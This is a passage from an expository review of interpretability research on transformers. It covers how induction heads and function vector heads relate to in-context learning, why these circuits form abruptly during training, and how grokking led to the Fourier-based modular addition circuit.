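They suggest two explanations. In the first, which they favour, induction is a stepping stone. The model learns it first because it is simpler, and some heads later switch to a mechanism that works better for few-shot tasks. This doesn't account for function vector heads that never had high induction scores. In the second, the heads come to do several things at once instead of switching, and their induction scores fall because their attention is spread over more functions. But function vector heads without much induction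 behaviour were important in the ablations, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the heads are useful because they combine both mechanisms.

If the first explanation is right, a mechanism that forms at a phase change can start an ability but contribute little to it in the finished model. The jump would have led researchers to a real mechanism that was at work when the ability appeared, even though ablating that mechanism at the end of training would have little effect on the ability.

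So far, the evidence that induction heads start few-shot learning is mostly about timing. Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time induction heads formed, long before function vector scores had risen much. Something other than function vectors therefore probably produced the early gains, and induction heads are the obvious candidate. Testing this would require removing induction heads at those early checkpoints.

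The heads that perform a function can also change while the function stays the same. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits in Pythia models over 300 billion tokens of training. One of their tasks was to complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". At the end of training, the models do this in three stages:

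1. Induction heads, together in most of the models with heads that detect duplicate tokens, supply information about the repeated name.
2. A second group of heads uses this information to direct the attention of later heads towards the other name.
3. "Name-mover" heads copy that name to the output, while another group lowers the probability of the repeated one.

In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads lost their roles too, and often a different head took over, but the model could still do the task. To find out whether it still did the task the same way, Tigges and colleagues measured each stage's share of the effect at successive checkpoints. For example, they compared the effect of cutting the second group's connections to the name-movers with that of cutting the connections from all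 earlier heads. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last stage, and stayed fairly stable once the circuit had formed. The same was true in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

An ablation that follows one head through training could therefore suggest that a mechanism has disappeared when it has only moved to another head. Yin and Steinhardt avoided this by also tracking the average score of the top heads at each checkpoint, and they found no general collapse of induction. In the name task, induction heads also remain part of a larger circuit, where they contribute by passing information to other heads. It is unclear how far this stability extends, because Tigges and colleagues could trace the algorithm only for one simple task in one family of models.

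### Training a model with less reason to copy

Yin and Steinhardt proposed testing the stepping-stone idea by removing induction heads during training. Şahin and colleagues did something close to this with a training method they call Hapax. Whenever a pair of adjacent tokens had already occurred in the text, they left the second token of the repeated pair out of the loss. If "urs" and "leys" had appeared together before, the model got no credit for predicting "leys" after a later "urs". The exact set of omitted positions is

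$$\mathcal{M} = \{\, j : \exists\, i < j \text{ such that } (x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \,\}$$

where $x_j$ is the token at position $j$. This covered 31.7% of the training tokens. Şahin and colleagues trained one model with a billion parameters this way and another normally, on the same 41.7 billion tokens.

Hapax greatly reduced copying. After 5,000 steps, the normal model completed repeated random sequences correctly 93.7% of the time and the Hapax model 13.3%. A third model, trained with the same number of tokens left out at random, scored 93.5%, so the loss of training signal alone can't explain the difference. In the normal model, 12 of 128 heads reached prefix-matching scores above 80%, most of them in a sudden spike. In the Hapax model only one head did, and it took 1,800 steps to develop. Six of the Hapax model's ten strongest prefix-matching heads lowered the probability of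 the token they attended to.

The Hapax model was worse at nearly all extractive tasks that showed a clear difference. But on 34 abstractive tasks with five examples each, it averaged 19.5% accuracy, compared with 20.6% for the normal model. It also developed function vector heads, which mattered for its performance. So the phase change doesn't seem to be a necessary first step for this kind of few-shot learning.

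Some abstractive tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one may appear in the examples by chance. When Şahin and colleagues prevented this, the normal model's average fell to 15.1% and the Hapax model's rose to 22.1%. The normal model had evidently been getting some answers by copying. But the 22.1% probably exaggerates the Hapax model's ability, because copying from the examples is always wrong on these prompts and Hapax training discourages such copying. Both models began to improve on these prompts at about the same point in training, which is more informative than their averages.

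The experiment has other limits. It did not eliminate prefix matching, so a weak form of induction might still have helped the other heads develop. A stricter version also left out pairs of similar tokens, which reduced copying further. When the answer was absent from the examples, its model still beat the normal one on 16 of the 26 tasks with clear differences. It did worse on most tasks under the standard test, though the stricter rule removed over half of the training signal. Accuracy was low for all the models, and the runs ended not long after the point where Yin and Steinhardt saw function vector heads appear. Şahin and colleagues found similar trends in a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters, but abilities that need larger models or longer training could depend on induction in ways these runs would not reveal.

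### What the token-loss difference measures

The original claim has more support when in-context learning is measured by the token-loss difference, as Olsson and colleagues did. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) estimated which training examples contributed most to the formation of induction heads in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They then retrained the models, either duplicating some of these examples or preventing them from affecting the weights. The examples made up at most 10% of the data. Duplicating them made induction heads form sooner and blocking them delayed the heads, while doing the same to random examples made little difference. In-context learning, measured by a close variant of the token-loss difference, changed along with the heads.

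Chen and colleagues call this direct causal evidence for the link, though they accept that a hidden common cause is possible. Training on repetitive text is a plausible one. The most influential examples were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX and strings of the same few characters. More training on such text should improve any mechanism that exploits repetition, and the in-context score would improve with it.

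Şahin and colleagues found that the token-loss difference depends heavily on repetition. In their normal model, it jumped suddenly, as usual, but the jump disappeared when they computed it only from tokens that copying could not predict. By this measure, the normal model was statistically indistinguishable from the Hapax model. The sharp improvement in in-context learning at the phase change therefore seems to be mainly an improvement in copying. Induction heads may well account for most of that improvement, but this would not explain how models learn from context in general.

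Function vector heads hardly affect this score partly because of how it is calculated. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports that removing function vector heads raises the loss more than removing induction heads does early in a text, after the first few tokens. The damage from removing function vector heads then largely stops growing, while the damage from removing induction heads keeps increasing with position. If a head reduces the loss by the same amount at the 50th and 500th tokens, its contribution cancels out when one loss is subtracted from the other. The token-loss difference can therefore miss a mechanism that helps throughout a text.

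The same experiments reproduced Yin and Steinhardt's split in three kinds of model: a standard one, one that gained layers during training, and one that ran the same layers repeatedly. In all three, function vector heads mattered more for few-shot accuracy and induction heads more for the token-loss difference. But when the experimenters removed larger shares of the induction heads, the two unusual designs relied on them more than the standard model did for both measures. The balance between the mechanisms therefore depends on architecture as well as size.

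Even copying may not depend on attention heads alone. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) studied eight small open models and found that removing the strongest induction head reduced performance on a synthetic copying test, but removing the MLP in the same layer reduced it as much or more. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, the score fell by 2.16 without the MLP and by 1.41 without the head. An MLP is a much larger part of the network than one head, so this doesn't show that the head is unimportant, but it makes it harder to attribute most of the copying ability to attention alone.

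## Why do induction heads form so suddenly?

Induction heads probably form suddenly because the circuit has several parts that are of little use without one another. While all the parts are weak, training hardly improves any of them. Once they begin to work together, improvement in each part speeds up learning in the others. Most of the evidence comes from small networks trained on artificial tasks, where a training run can take minutes and researchers can choose the data and hold some parts of the circuit fixed while the rest learns.

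### Learning from context or memorising

*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) introduced the task behind much of this work. Each training sequence contains eight images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a ninth image whose label the network has to predict. The images come from a collection of 1,623 characters, with 20 drawings of each. Because a character keeps the same label throughout training, the network can either store the labels in its weights or find the same character earlier in the sequence and copy the label that follows it, as an induction head would.

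Two tests show which of these a network has learned. In the first, the sequence contains two new characters whose labels the experimenters reassign each time, so memorised labels don't help. In the second, the last image is a familiar character that doesn't appear earlier in the sequence, so the network can label it only from memory.

Whether the network learned from context or memorised depended on the training data. Chan and colleagues call a sequence "bursty" if the character to be labelled appears three times among the eight examples. A second character also appears three times, so choosing the most common label isn't enough. The more bursty sequences they used, the better the network learned from context and the less it memorised. Increasing the number of characters, which made each one rarer, had the same effect. Learning from context required both burstiness and a large number of rare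 characters. It also improved when the drawings of a character varied more, apparently because variation hindered memorising more than matching.

In these experiments a network either memorised characters or learned them from context, whereas language models do both. Chan and colleagues got a network to do both by making some characters much more common than others, with the probability of the $x$-th most common character proportional to $1/x^{\alpha}$. At $\alpha = 0$, where all characters are equally common, the network only learned from context. At $\alpha = 1$ it memorised the ten most common characters and still learned new ones from context. At higher values it lost the ability to use context. Word frequencies in natural languages also follow this formula with $\alpha$ close to 1. The match is suggestive, but the best value may depend on the details of training. The data aren't sufficient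 on their own, since recurrent networks of the same size never learned from context.

### Holding parts of the circuit fixed

These experiments show when a network learns to use context, but not why it learns so abruptly. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* studies this question with a simpler version of the task. Each sequence has only two labelled images before the final one, and the labels change from sequence to sequence, so memorising them doesn't help. The network has two layers of eight heads and no MLPs, and it learns the task in about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop.

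The loss first falls to 0.69 nats, the loss from choosing at random between two options, and stays there. The network has learned that the answer is one of the two labels in the sequence, but not which one. Then the loss drops rapidly to almost zero as the induction heads form.

To find out what ends the plateau, the experimenters used a method they call clamping. At every training step, they replaced chosen internal signals with the values a perfectly working part would produce, and let the rest of the network learn around them. If the plateau disappears, it must have depended on the network having to learn the clamped part. They fixed signals instead of weights because two networks can store the same information in different directions of the residual stream. When they gave a network a trained first layer that had started from different random weights, its second layer learned much more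 slowly than with a trained first layer that had started from the network's own initial weights.

They divided the circuit into three parts. The first-layer heads *record* at each label which image came before it. The second-layer head *matches* the final image against these records and attends to the correct label. It then *copies* that label to the output.

| Parts held fixed | Parts left to learn | Loss curve |
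|---|---|---|
| None | Recording, matching, copying | Long plateau, then a drop |
| Recording | Matching, copying | Plateau, then a much sharper drop |
| Copying | Recording, matching | Short plateau, then a quick drop |
| Recording, copying | Matching | Close to a smooth decline |
| Recording, matching | Copying | Smooth decline |

The loss dropped suddenly when the network had to learn matching together with either recording or copying, while matching or copying alone improved fairly smoothly. The experimenters didn't test recording together with copying, or recording alone, so it is an assumption that recording alone improves smoothly. The importance of copying was unexpected, because earlier accounts had treated it as easy and concentrated on how the head finds the right position. It also fits the smeared-key experiment, in which a one-layer language model still went through a phase change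 although its architecture supplied the information about preceding tokens.

The division also explains how the data affect the timing. Increasing the number of either characters or labels delayed the drop. Clamping showed that more characters slowed matching but not copying, while more labels slowed copying but not matching.

### Why a product changes abruptly

The experimenters compare the circuit to a product of three quantities that the network has to learn. In the simplest case each part is a single number, $a$, $b$ or $c$, whose correct value is 1, and the loss is

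$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2$$

Training changes $a$ at each step by an amount proportional to $bc\,(1 - abc)$, and the rules for $b$ and $c$ have the same form. How fast $a$ changes therefore depends on how large $b$ and $c$ already are. Suppose all three start at 0.1 and each step moves $a$ by $0.01 \times bc\,(1-abc)$. In the last column below, $b$ and $c$ are instead fixed at 1.

| Steps | Each part, all three learning | Product $abc$ | Product when only $a$ has to learn |
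|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 250 | 0.13 | 0.002 | 0.93 |
| 500 | 0.20 | 0.008 | 0.99 |
| 750 | 0.39 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

When all three parts learn together, the loss falls by only about 11% in the first 750 steps. In the next 250 steps, it falls to less than 1% of its starting value. The delay has two causes. The product of three small numbers is far smaller than any of them, so early progress barely changes the output. The factor $bc$ also starts at 0.01, so $a$ gets very little training signal until $b$ and $c$ have grown. With $b$ and $c$ fixed at 1, $bc$ is 1 from the beginning, and $a$ learns fastest at the start.

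If all three parts started at exactly zero, there would be no signal to train them. That starting point is a saddle point, where the loss has zero slope but falls in some directions and rises in others. Increasing all three parts from zero to a small value $\varepsilon$ lowers the loss by only about $\varepsilon^3$, compared with $\varepsilon^2$ for a product of two parts, so a circuit with more parts should take longer to leave the plateau.

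Each part develops smoothly only when the others are already in place. During ordinary training the parts accelerate together, as the second column of the table shows, which makes it hard to identify the causes of a phase change by measuring a network's internals at successive checkpoints. When the experimenters measured copying this way, it too seemed to appear abruptly, though it had developed smoothly when the other parts were clamped in place. For this reason, *What needs to go right for an induction head?* classes such measurements, which Gautam Reddy had earlier used to study how induction heads form, as correlational evidence.

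A real attention head is more complicated than one number, but the comparison is useful because it predicts what happens in the clamping experiments, where removing one of the interacting parts shortens the plateau and removing two nearly eliminates it.

### Why several heads do the same job

All eight heads in the second layer showed some induction behaviour by the end of training, though one was much stronger than the others. The network still answered about 98% of sequences correctly with only that head switched on, and about 98% with only that head switched off, so the weaker heads together can replace the strongest one. Removing any single weaker head made almost no difference. Removing heads one at a time, as most of the ablations behind the original claims about induction heads did, could therefore easily lead researchers to conclude that a weaker head does nothing.

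The network didn't need this redundancy to learn the task. Trained with only one working head in the second layer, it learned the task almost perfectly, whichever head the experimenters chose. But the drop came later than with all eight heads, so the extra heads seem to help mainly by speeding up learning.

The head that learned fastest alone was also the first to form in the full network, and it became the strongest. The other heads didn't follow this pattern, and the second to form was one of the slowest to learn alone. The later heads may form to correct the first one's mistakes, but the experimenters found evidence both for and against this and left the question open.

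### How attention creates a product

The three-part product is a simplified model of the circuit. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) derive a similar interaction from the equations for how an attention layer learns. In their simplest task, the network receives a sequence of $T$ random vectors, each with $d$ entries, and the right answer depends only on the last vector. The network has to learn both where to attend and how to turn that vector into the answer.

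Let $w$ measure how well it has learned the second of these, and let $\Delta a$ be the attention score of the last position minus that of any other. Both start at zero. Early in training they change approximately as follows:

$$\frac{dw}{dt} \approx \frac{1 + \Delta a}{T\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \frac{d\,\Delta a}{dt} \approx \frac{w}{T\sqrt{d}}$$

At first only $w$ grows, and slowly, because the network spreads its attention evenly and the useful vector receives just $1/T$ of it. Training doesn't push attention toward the last position until $w$ has grown a little. After that, better attention gives a clearer signal for learning $w$, a larger $w$ gives a stronger signal for learning attention, and the loss drops sharply. The length of the plateau is proportional to $T\sqrt{d}$, up to a slowly growing factor.

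Zucchet and colleagues then trained two-layer transformers on a task that calls for an induction head. The network is given a list of paired tokens, followed by the first token of one of the pairs, and must output the second. The time it took to reach 5% accuracy grew roughly as the number of pairs to the power 2.25, so doubling the number of pairs made it almost five times as long. They suggest that the exponent is so high because two attention layers must each learn to pick out a few positions, and each adds to the delay. Both layers learned at the same time and produced a single drop, which they note is consistent with Reddy's results. Muşat and colleagues derived a similar result for a modified transformer on a minimal task, where the time before an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length. They also proved that training in this setting stays within 19 dimensions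 of the space of possible weights, and found that only three of these account for the emergence of the head.

Repetition in the training data shortens the plateau before the ability appears. If the relevant token appears $B$ times in a sequence, evenly spread attention already puts $B$ times as much weight on it, and in the simplified model the plateau is about $B$ times shorter. Repetition across sequences helps less directly. If some tokens are unusually common during training, the network learns to handle those first. This pushes attention toward the right position, which then helps with all the other tokens. On the paired-token task, repetition within a sequence made the ability appear up to about four times as early, and repetition across sequences up to about twice as early, even when the test sequences had no repetition.

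This may explain Chan and colleagues' finding about bursty data, since an induction head that forms early can lower the loss before the network has memorised much. But too much repetition made the networks generalise worse. For example, when the same pair occurs several times in a list, a network can often get the answer by choosing the most common partner token, but this rule doesn't work when nothing repeats.

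### How a simpler solution can delay the circuit

A network may also stay on a plateau because it has found a simpler solution that works fairly well. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) studied this with Markov chains, random sequences in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current one. Each training sequence came from a new chain, so the network had to estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself. Most experiments used only two or three tokens.

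With $k$ possible tokens, a near-optimal estimate of the probability that token $j$ follows token $i$ is

$$\hat{P}_{ij} = \frac{c_{ij} + 1}{N_i + k}$$

where $N_i$ is the number of times the sequence has moved on from $i$, and $c_{ij}$ is how many of those times $j$ came next. Suppose there are two tokens, A and B, and B has followed A on four occasions out of five. The estimate for B after another A is then 5/7, or about 71%. This is the bigram solution, since it counts pairs. The cruder unigram solution counts how often each token has appeared overall. If A and B have been about equally common, it gives B only about 50%.

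The networks first gave all tokens the same probability. They quickly found the unigram solution and stayed close to it for a long time, then switched rapidly to the bigram solution. At the switch, they formed an induction head that averages over the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token. One-layer networks never made the switch.

To test whether the unigram solution helps or hinders learning of the bigram one, Edelman and colleagues trained networks on chains in which overall frequencies carry no information. These networks learned the bigram solution much faster and without a long plateau, even when tested on the original kind of chain. The unigram solution therefore seems to slow learning of the bigram one. But they cite other learning problems in which a simple partial solution speeds up learning.

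They explain the delay with a simplified two-layer model. At the start of training, the signal to the first layer mostly favours attending to the current token instead of the previous one. This, together with a second layer that has not yet learned to match tokens, produces the unigram solution. Here too, one part of the circuit has to wait for another, because the first layer gets a clear signal to look one token back only after the second layer has begun to match.

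The simplified model also predicted that, on its way to the solution, the first layer would start attending to the tokens one, three, five and so on places back, although only the previous token is useful. Edelman and colleagues found this pattern in real transformers shortly before the final drop in loss. This is good evidence for their explanation, because there would be little other reason to expect the pattern.

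### Why in-context learning can fade

An ability that appears suddenly may not last. Singh, Chan and colleagues (*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, 2023) trained networks on data where memorising and using the context both give the right answer. The networks first learned to use the context, then lost this ability and relied on memory, while their training loss kept falling. This happened across a range of model sizes and datasets.

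Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, traced the change in a two-layer network without MLPs. They used 12,800 characters with fixed labels, and the right character always appeared in the sequence. The network's final solution was a hybrid in which it had memorised each character's label but could give that label only if it appeared somewhere in the sequence. When they swapped the two labels in a sequence, the network gave the label paired with the character in that sequence early in training, and the memorised label later.

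The second-layer heads hardly changed during this transition, but the first-layer heads switched from attending to the previous token to attending to the current token. The experimenters confirmed this by putting the second layer from the end of training into earlier checkpoints. Each checkpoint from after the initial plateau behaved much as it had with its own second layer. The former induction heads were therefore still copying labels, but they now found the label through memorised associations.

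The hybrid can help the context-based solution form, even though the hybrid later replaces it, because the two share the second layer. When the labels changed from sequence to sequence, so that only the context could help, the network got stuck on a long plateau, but it learned quickly once the experimenters gave it the finished second layer from the ordinary run. That layer might have kept traces of the period when the network used the context, so they repeated the test with second layers from a network trained only on sequences where the hybrid works and the context-based solution doesn't. Only layers from a middle stretch of that run allowed the network to learn from context.

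Singh and colleagues describe this by extending the product model. The context-based solution is a product $abc$ and the hybrid is a product $dbc$, where $b$ and $c$ stand for the shared second layer. In their simulation, $a$ is learned faster than $d$, but the hybrid eventually reaches a lower loss. A penalty prevents the network from keeping both $a$ and $d$, so the context-based solution appears first and then fades, as in the real network.

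The model implies that learning from context should persist if it is as accurate as the hybrid. One disadvantage of learning from context is that the drawing in the sequence usually differs from the one the network has to label. When the experimenters made the two drawings identical, learning from context persisted. It also persisted in a 12-layer network with MLPs, but that comparison is weaker, because the ability fades more slowly in larger networks, and the 12-layer network trained without this change had not completely lost it by the end of the run.

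### Evidence from natural text

Olsson and colleagues had already observed the sudden change in language models. Chen and colleagues found some support for the effect of repetition in these models too, by duplicating repetitive training examples and making induction heads form sooner. Their finding agrees with the direction of Zucchet and colleagues' results but doesn't test the formulas. Zucchet and colleagues call for work on more realistic data.

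The clamping results and the delay caused by the unigram solution come only from artificial tasks, and both papers leave natural language to later research. Clamping would be harder in natural language because experimenters have to specify what a perfect part would do at every position, and ordinary text often has no single right place to attend. The fading of in-context learning also has no clear counterpart in models trained on natural language. Some heads in the Pythia models changed roles, but induction did not collapse overall.

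*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) compares three language models with about a billion parameters and finds that timing varies a great deal. The induction circuit reached its final size after 20 to 23 billion tokens in two models trained on the DCLM dataset, but after about 6 billion in one trained on the Pile. The models also developed attention sinks, which are tokens, usually the first in a text, that draw a disproportionate share of the heads' attention. The sinks formed more than ten times later than induction in the DCLM models, and they formed abruptly in only one of the three models. Zucchet and colleagues had suggested that learning to concentrate attention on a few tokens is especially likely to produce sudden changes, but in the case of attention sinks, models can learn to do so gradually.

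## How did delayed generalization lead to the Fourier circuit?

Delayed generalization led to the Fourier circuit mainly by giving researchers a puzzle about networks small enough to analyze in detail. Researchers could not tell from the jump in test accuracy which parts of a network to examine. Neel Nanda, who had worked on both of Anthropic's induction head papers, found the circuit by reading the weights of a network that had finished training, and only then traced it back through earlier checkpoints. Two other groups had already plotted such networks' weights and found the numbers arranged in a circle, but the plots did not show how a network used the circle to add.

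### Filling in a table

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to complete tables of simple operations, such as addition modulo 97. To add modulo 97, one adds two numbers from 0 to 96 and subtracts 97 if the total is 97 or more. They trained each network on part of a table and tested whether it could fill in the rest. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the network could learn that 5 comes after 4 only from how the symbols combined.

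In their most striking run, Power and colleagues trained a network on half the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy was almost perfect in under 1,000 steps, but test accuracy barely improved until about 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to catch up. They named this effect grokking. The delay was longer when the network saw less of the table. On a harder task, combining rearrangements of five objects, when networks trained on about 25 to 30% of the table, cutting the training data by 1% lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%. With much more data, training and test accuracy rose closer together. Weight decay helped more than any other change they tried, and more than halved the data the networks needed compared with most of the alternatives.

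They also examined the last layer of some of the networks that had generalised. This layer has one vector of weights for each possible answer, and they plotted these vectors with t-SNE, which places similar vectors close together in two dimensions. For a network trained on modular addition, the answers formed a ring in which each number sat next to the numbers 8 above and 8 below it. The structure was clearer in networks trained with weight decay. Power and colleagues suggested that such plots might one day help people develop intuitions about unfamiliar mathematical objects, but they didn't investigate how the network computed its answers.

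### What structured embeddings can explain

A group at MIT proposed that the structure was the reason the networks generalised. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, began with ordinary addition and a simplified network that adds the embeddings of its two inputs and passes the sum to a decoder, a small MLP that produces the answer. Suppose the network has learned from its training examples that 6 + 8 = 14. If its embeddings satisfy

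$$E_5 + E_9 = E_6 + E_8$$

then the decoder receives exactly the same input for 5 + 9, and must give the same answer even though it has never seen that pair. Liu and colleagues call four embeddings with this property a parallelogram. They measured the quality of a set of embeddings by the share of all possible parallelograms that it contained, and found that the accuracy they predicted from the embeddings agreed well with the network's actual accuracy.

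The same reasoning predicts how much data the network needs. Each pair of training examples with the same answer pushes four embeddings towards a parallelogram, and with enough such pairs, the embeddings can only form an evenly spaced line. For the numbers 0 to 9, the theory predicted a threshold of about 40% of all possible examples, which matched the results from trained networks.

Liu and colleagues then trained a transformer on addition modulo 53 and plotted its embeddings using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They saw no structure while the network had only memorised its examples, but when it generalised perfectly, the embeddings formed a circle. They cautioned that any method of reducing many dimensions to two can miss structure, so the network may have started forming the circle before it appeared in the plots. When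 they projected the untrained embeddings onto the axes from the end of training, some of the structure was already there.

This was good evidence that structured embeddings matter, but it left out most of the mechanism. In the simplified network, the experimenters had built in the step that combines the two inputs, whereas a transformer has to learn it. A circular embedding also doesn't determine how the network calculates the answer, because different decoders can use the same circle in different ways.

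Delayed generalization also does not always involve learning a better representation. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression, which has no embeddings to organise. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and argued that representation learning explains only why the effect is so dramatic on tasks like modular addition.

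### From periodic weights to an algorithm

Tom Lieberum, who had earlier looked for induction heads in public models, simplified the network further. According to the credits in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022), he reproduced grokking on modular subtraction and showed that a single-layer transformer was enough, even without the usual rescaling step. He also noticed that its weights and internal signals were strongly periodic, meaning they rose and fell at regular intervals as the input number increased.

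Nanda did most of the remaining work. In *Interlude*, a blog post from the time, he describes the project as independent research that he took up after leaving Anthropic. He said on the podcast AXRP (2023) that he had no idea why grokking happened but thought he ought to be able to reverse engineer such a tiny model. He spent a week and a half studying the weights before he saw what the network was doing, and another week or two refining the account. He had not predicted the algorithm, and nothing in the training had been designed to encourage it. He also said he knew of a DeepMind researcher who had come up with the same algorithm independently, so finding it probably didn't depend on one person's lucky guess.

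Most of his tools came from the work on induction heads. Like Elhage and colleagues, he multiplied together matrices that act one after another and studied the product. Because the weights were periodic, he also described each matrix in terms of waves instead of individual numbers.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) give the full analysis in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their main network adds modulo 113. It reads three tokens, the numbers $a$ and $b$ and an equals sign, and produces its answer at the equals sign. It has one layer, with four attention heads and an MLP of 512 neurons (a neuron is one entry of the MLP's expanded vector). There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, and the network trained on a random 30% of them, with weight decay set to 1. Each step used the whole training set, so one step was also one epoch, or full pass through the data.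 Training accuracy soon reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed low until around 10,000 epochs, then rose to nearly 100%. The same thing happened in all five runs, which started from different random weights. *Grokking on modular addition*, a public replication, reports that a run with these settings takes about 21 minutes on one graphics processor.

### How the circuit adds

The circuit treats each number as a rotation. It divides a full turn into 113 equal steps and represents the number $a$ as a turn of $ka$ steps, where $k$ is a fixed whole number that Nanda and colleagues call a frequency. Making one turn after another adds their angles, and a total of more than a full turn wraps around, as in addition modulo 113. With $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, the calculation goes as follows.

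1. The embedding turns $a$ into $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, and does the same for $b$. This sounds difficult but isn't, because the network never needs the sine of an arbitrary number. It only has to store 113 values in a lookup table, which is what an embedding is.

2. The attention heads and the MLP combine the two rotations into one. Let $\alpha$ stand for the angle $w_k a$ and $\beta$ for the angle $w_k b$, so that the combined angle $\alpha+\beta$ is $w_k(a+b)$. Then

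$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\,\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

3. For each candidate answer $c$, the output weights turn the result back by $c$ steps and measure how close it comes to the starting position:

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c)$$

4. The network adds these scores over several frequencies to get the logit of $c$. At the right answer the rotations cancel and every cosine equals 1, its largest possible value.

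The second step is the hard one for a neural network because it requires multiplying a signal from $a$ by a signal from $b$, and matrices can only add and rescale signals. In the third step, $\cos(w_k c)$ and $\sin(w_k c)$ are fixed numbers for each candidate, so the network can store them as weights.

The network computes the products with its nonlinear parts, attention and the MLP. In attention, weights that depend on the inputs multiply values that also depend on the inputs. In the MLP, each neuron outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Applying this function to a sum creates products, much as squaring $p + q$ creates the term $2pq$. It also creates unneeded terms, such as $\cos(w_k a)$ on its own, but the output weights combine many neurons so that these terms cancel.

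A smaller modulus makes the arithmetic easy to follow. To compute 3 + 5 modulo 7 with $k = 1$, the circuit represents 3 as three sevenths of a turn (154.3°) and 5 as five sevenths (257.1°). Their cosines are −0.901 and −0.223, and their sines 0.434 and −0.975. The formulas in step 2 then give

$$\cos(w(3+5)) = (-0.901)(-0.223) - (0.434)(-0.975) \approx 0.623$$

$$\sin(w(3+5)) = (0.434)(-0.223) + (-0.901)(-0.975) \approx 0.782$$

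These are the cosine and sine of 51.4°, which is one seventh of a turn, so the combined rotation stands for 1. Step 3 scores every candidate answer $c$ against this rotation. For $c = 1$ the score is 0.623² + 0.782² = 1, and for $c = 2$ it is 0.62. The right answer is 1, since 3 + 5 = 8 and 8 − 7 = 1.

### Why one frequency is not enough

With a single frequency, the right answer always gets the highest score, but the margin may be very small. The table gives the scores for 3 + 5 modulo 7 at frequencies 1, 2 and 3. Frequencies 4, 5 and 6 would give the same scores, because turning forwards or backwards by $k$ steps gives the same cosine.

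| Candidate answer | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 0 or 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 3 or 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 4 or 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

The highest-scoring wrong answers differ by frequency. They are 0 and 2 at $k = 1$, and 4 and 5 at $k = 2$. Only the right answer scores well at every frequency, so adding the scores increases its lead from 0.38 to 3.5.

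At modulus 113, the problem with a single frequency is much worse. At $k = 1$ the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours about 0.9985, a lead of roughly 0.0015. Because 113 is prime, choosing another frequency only changes which wrong answers come second. To put the right answer ahead by 10 in the logits, the network would have to multiply this wave by about 6,500, and weight decay penalizes such large multipliers.

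The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −1.97. The next-highest scores, about 2.59, would belong to the numbers 16 above and 16 below the right answer. The right answer would therefore lead by 2.41, more than 1,500 times its lead with one frequency, and multiplying the scores by about 4 would raise that lead to 10.

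The frequencies may also explain the ring that Power and colleagues plotted, in which neighbouring numbers differ by 8. A wave with $k = 12$ would arrange the numbers modulo 97 in this order. Since 12 × 8 = 96, adding 8 moves the point 96/97 of the way around the circle, to the position next to where it started.

### Waves in the weights

The first evidence for this account is that the network's embeddings consist mostly of waves at a few frequencies. A Fourier transform rewrites any list of 113 numbers as a constant plus a cosine and a sine wave at each of 56 frequencies. It only describes the same numbers in another way, so it can't create a pattern. Weights without periodic structure would be spread over all 56 frequencies. Nanda and colleagues found that only six were substantially present in the embedding matrix, and that later parts of the network significantly used five.

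The strong weight decay that led the network to generalise also helped make this pattern so clear. Nanda and Lieberum point out that it shrinks unused weights almost to zero. This removed much of the clutter that would have made the network harder to interpret.

They also explain the circles that the earlier groups had seen. If the two directions in a plot correspond to the cosine and sine of the same frequency, the numbers fall on a circle. In their own network, though, the two largest principal components belonged to different frequencies, so the numbers did not form a circle. A researcher who relied on the usual plot could have missed the structure, as Liu and colleagues had warned.

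Periodic embeddings alone don't show that the network carries out the later steps, so Nanda and colleagues examined the matrix that converts the activity of the 512 neurons into logits for the 113 answers. A matrix of this size could respond to up to 113 independent patterns of activity, but this one responded almost entirely to ten: a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. When they subtracted these ten, the square root of the matrix's summed squared entries fell to less than 0.55% of its original value.

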